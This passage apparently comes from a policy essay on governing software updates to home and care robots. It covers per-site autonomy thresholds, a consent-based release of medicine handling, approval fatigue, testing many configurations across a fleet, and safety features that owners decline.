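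The proposal would also require robots to qualify for more autonomy separately at each site. To move from supervised to conditional autonomy in a care home, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours, no more than one intervention per 400 hours and no unresolved serious incident. Permission would lapse automatically if its record got worse. These thresholds have not been validated, and 400 hours is short. By the rule of three, a robot that completed them without an incident could still average as many as one every 133 hours.

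The contract and the autonomy limits work well together because the contract restricts what the robot may do and the limits restrict how long it may do it unsupervised. But neither gives an authority a way to recertify the robot. Nguyen and colleagues note that robot safety standards assume fixed behaviour, that there is no agreed method for auditing changes a robot makes to itself, and that it is unclear who is responsible if such a change hurts somebody.

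### A home robot that can handle medicines

Suppose a home robot is allowed to fetch small objects, and its maker has trained a new model that can also read medicine labels, open bottles and count out tablets. The old model could do none of this, so nobody wrote a rule about it. The existing permission covers a bottle of tablets as well as a pair of glasses, so comparing the old and new permission lists would show no change to ask the owner about. The maker must therefore first create a separate permission for medicines and set it to off.

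A careful release could then go like this:

1. Before the release, the maker replays saved requests to both models with the medicine permission off. Eide and Holt describe the right response when a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin: it declines without upsetting the person, calls the nursing staff and records the request. In a private home, the robot would call the daughter. If the new model hands over the medicine in even one test, the maker stops the release.
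2. Overnight, the robot installs a security fix and stores the new model next to the old one. The new model takes over the robot's existing chores, but a separate program blocks it from picking up, opening or handing over medicines.
3. The next day, the daughter gets a request on her phone. She can leave the function off, allow spoken reminders, or let the robot bring a closed container when her mother asks for it. If she ignores the request, the function stays off. The maker doesn't offer to let the robot count out doses by itself.
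4. The robot asks the mother too, because they are her medicines. If either of them says no, nothing changes.
5. The robot records the old and new model versions, the change in permissions, who agreed to it and when. If the function is on, it also records which container it brought and at what time. These records stay in the home unless the family shares them, since they reveal the mother's illnesses.

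Eide and Holt would be stricter about clinical tasks. Health staff would remain responsible for them, and a robot could at most assist under continuous supervision. Bringing a closed medicine bottle might count as an ordinary delivery, but choosing the dose would be clinical. A robot's good record in a care home would not count as evidence for using it in a private house, where no staff are on duty to step in.

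If the family changes its mind, the daughter turns the permission off and the robot stops at once, without a download. If the new model is also worse at other chores, she can return to the old one and keep the security fix, because the maker delivered the fix separately. By then the robot may have learned a routine, such as bringing the tablets after breakfast. Gong and colleagues point out that skills that grew out of a problem can remain after its source is removed, so the robot also has to delete or retest that routine.

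None of these measures helps if the mother has already swallowed the wrong tablet. Gong and colleagues treat restoring the software and containing its physical consequences as separate tasks. Her doctor may most need the record of which bottle the robot brought and when.

The program that blocks medicines is the weak point because it has to recognise them, and tablets in an unlabelled weekly box can look like sweets. Until such a program is reliable, the family could keep the medicines in a cupboard that the robot can't physically open, which no update can change.

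### Too many requests

*Governable Individuals* warns that signing becomes a ritual when people are asked to do it too often. A home with 15 connected devices that each update monthly would get 180 requests a year if every update needed approval. If approval were needed only for updates that add an action or reduce supervision, and one update in 20 did so, the home would get nine. That seems manageable, though a household with several AI agents could easily get more.

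Qin and colleagues suggest a lighter approval for routine extensions within limits the owner has already set. For instance, an owner could agree in advance that the robot may learn to handle new kinds of laundry, but still want to be told about anything hot or sharp. The limits need to be narrow, because a category such as "kitchen help" would bring back the open-ended consent that makes the argument from prior agreement weak.

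### A fleet with many settings

Letting owners choose which functions to turn on also makes a fleet harder to test. If they can turn ten functions on or off independently, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. A fleet of 2 million devices spread evenly across them would have about 1,950 in each. If a fault occurred in only one combination, about once per million device-days, those 1,950 devices would have to run for more than four years (about 3 million device-days) for the fault to have a 95% chance of appearing.

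In practice, most owners would choose from a few common combinations of functions, and a fault in one function usually doesn't depend on all the others. Makers can also give every device the same software and vary only the permissions, which is much easier than maintaining 1,024 versions. If owners enable a function gradually, the result is a kind of staged rollout, though enthusiasts will be the first to use it.

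### Safety improvements that people decline

An owner who can refuse new powers may also refuse ones that protect other people. Automatic braking is a new power, since the car brakes without being told to. If a fifth of owners never answer the request to turn it on, the fleet loses a fifth of the safety benefit, and some of the people hurt will be in other cars.

*Governable Individuals* cites earlier software for AI agents that narrows permissions automatically and asks a person only before widening them. That default is sensible for a coding agent but suits physical devices less well, because removing an ability can also be dangerous. Someone who relies on a robot to help them out of bed needs a warning before an update removes that function, even if the change is made for safety.

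Emergency functions that protect others could be installed without the owner's consent if the maker announces them and an independent reviewer has confirmed that they do more good than harm. Without that check, a maker could call almost any new function a safety improvement. European vehicle authorities already examine braking and steering changes before release, so they could check the safety claim in the same review, but most home robots have no equivalent review.
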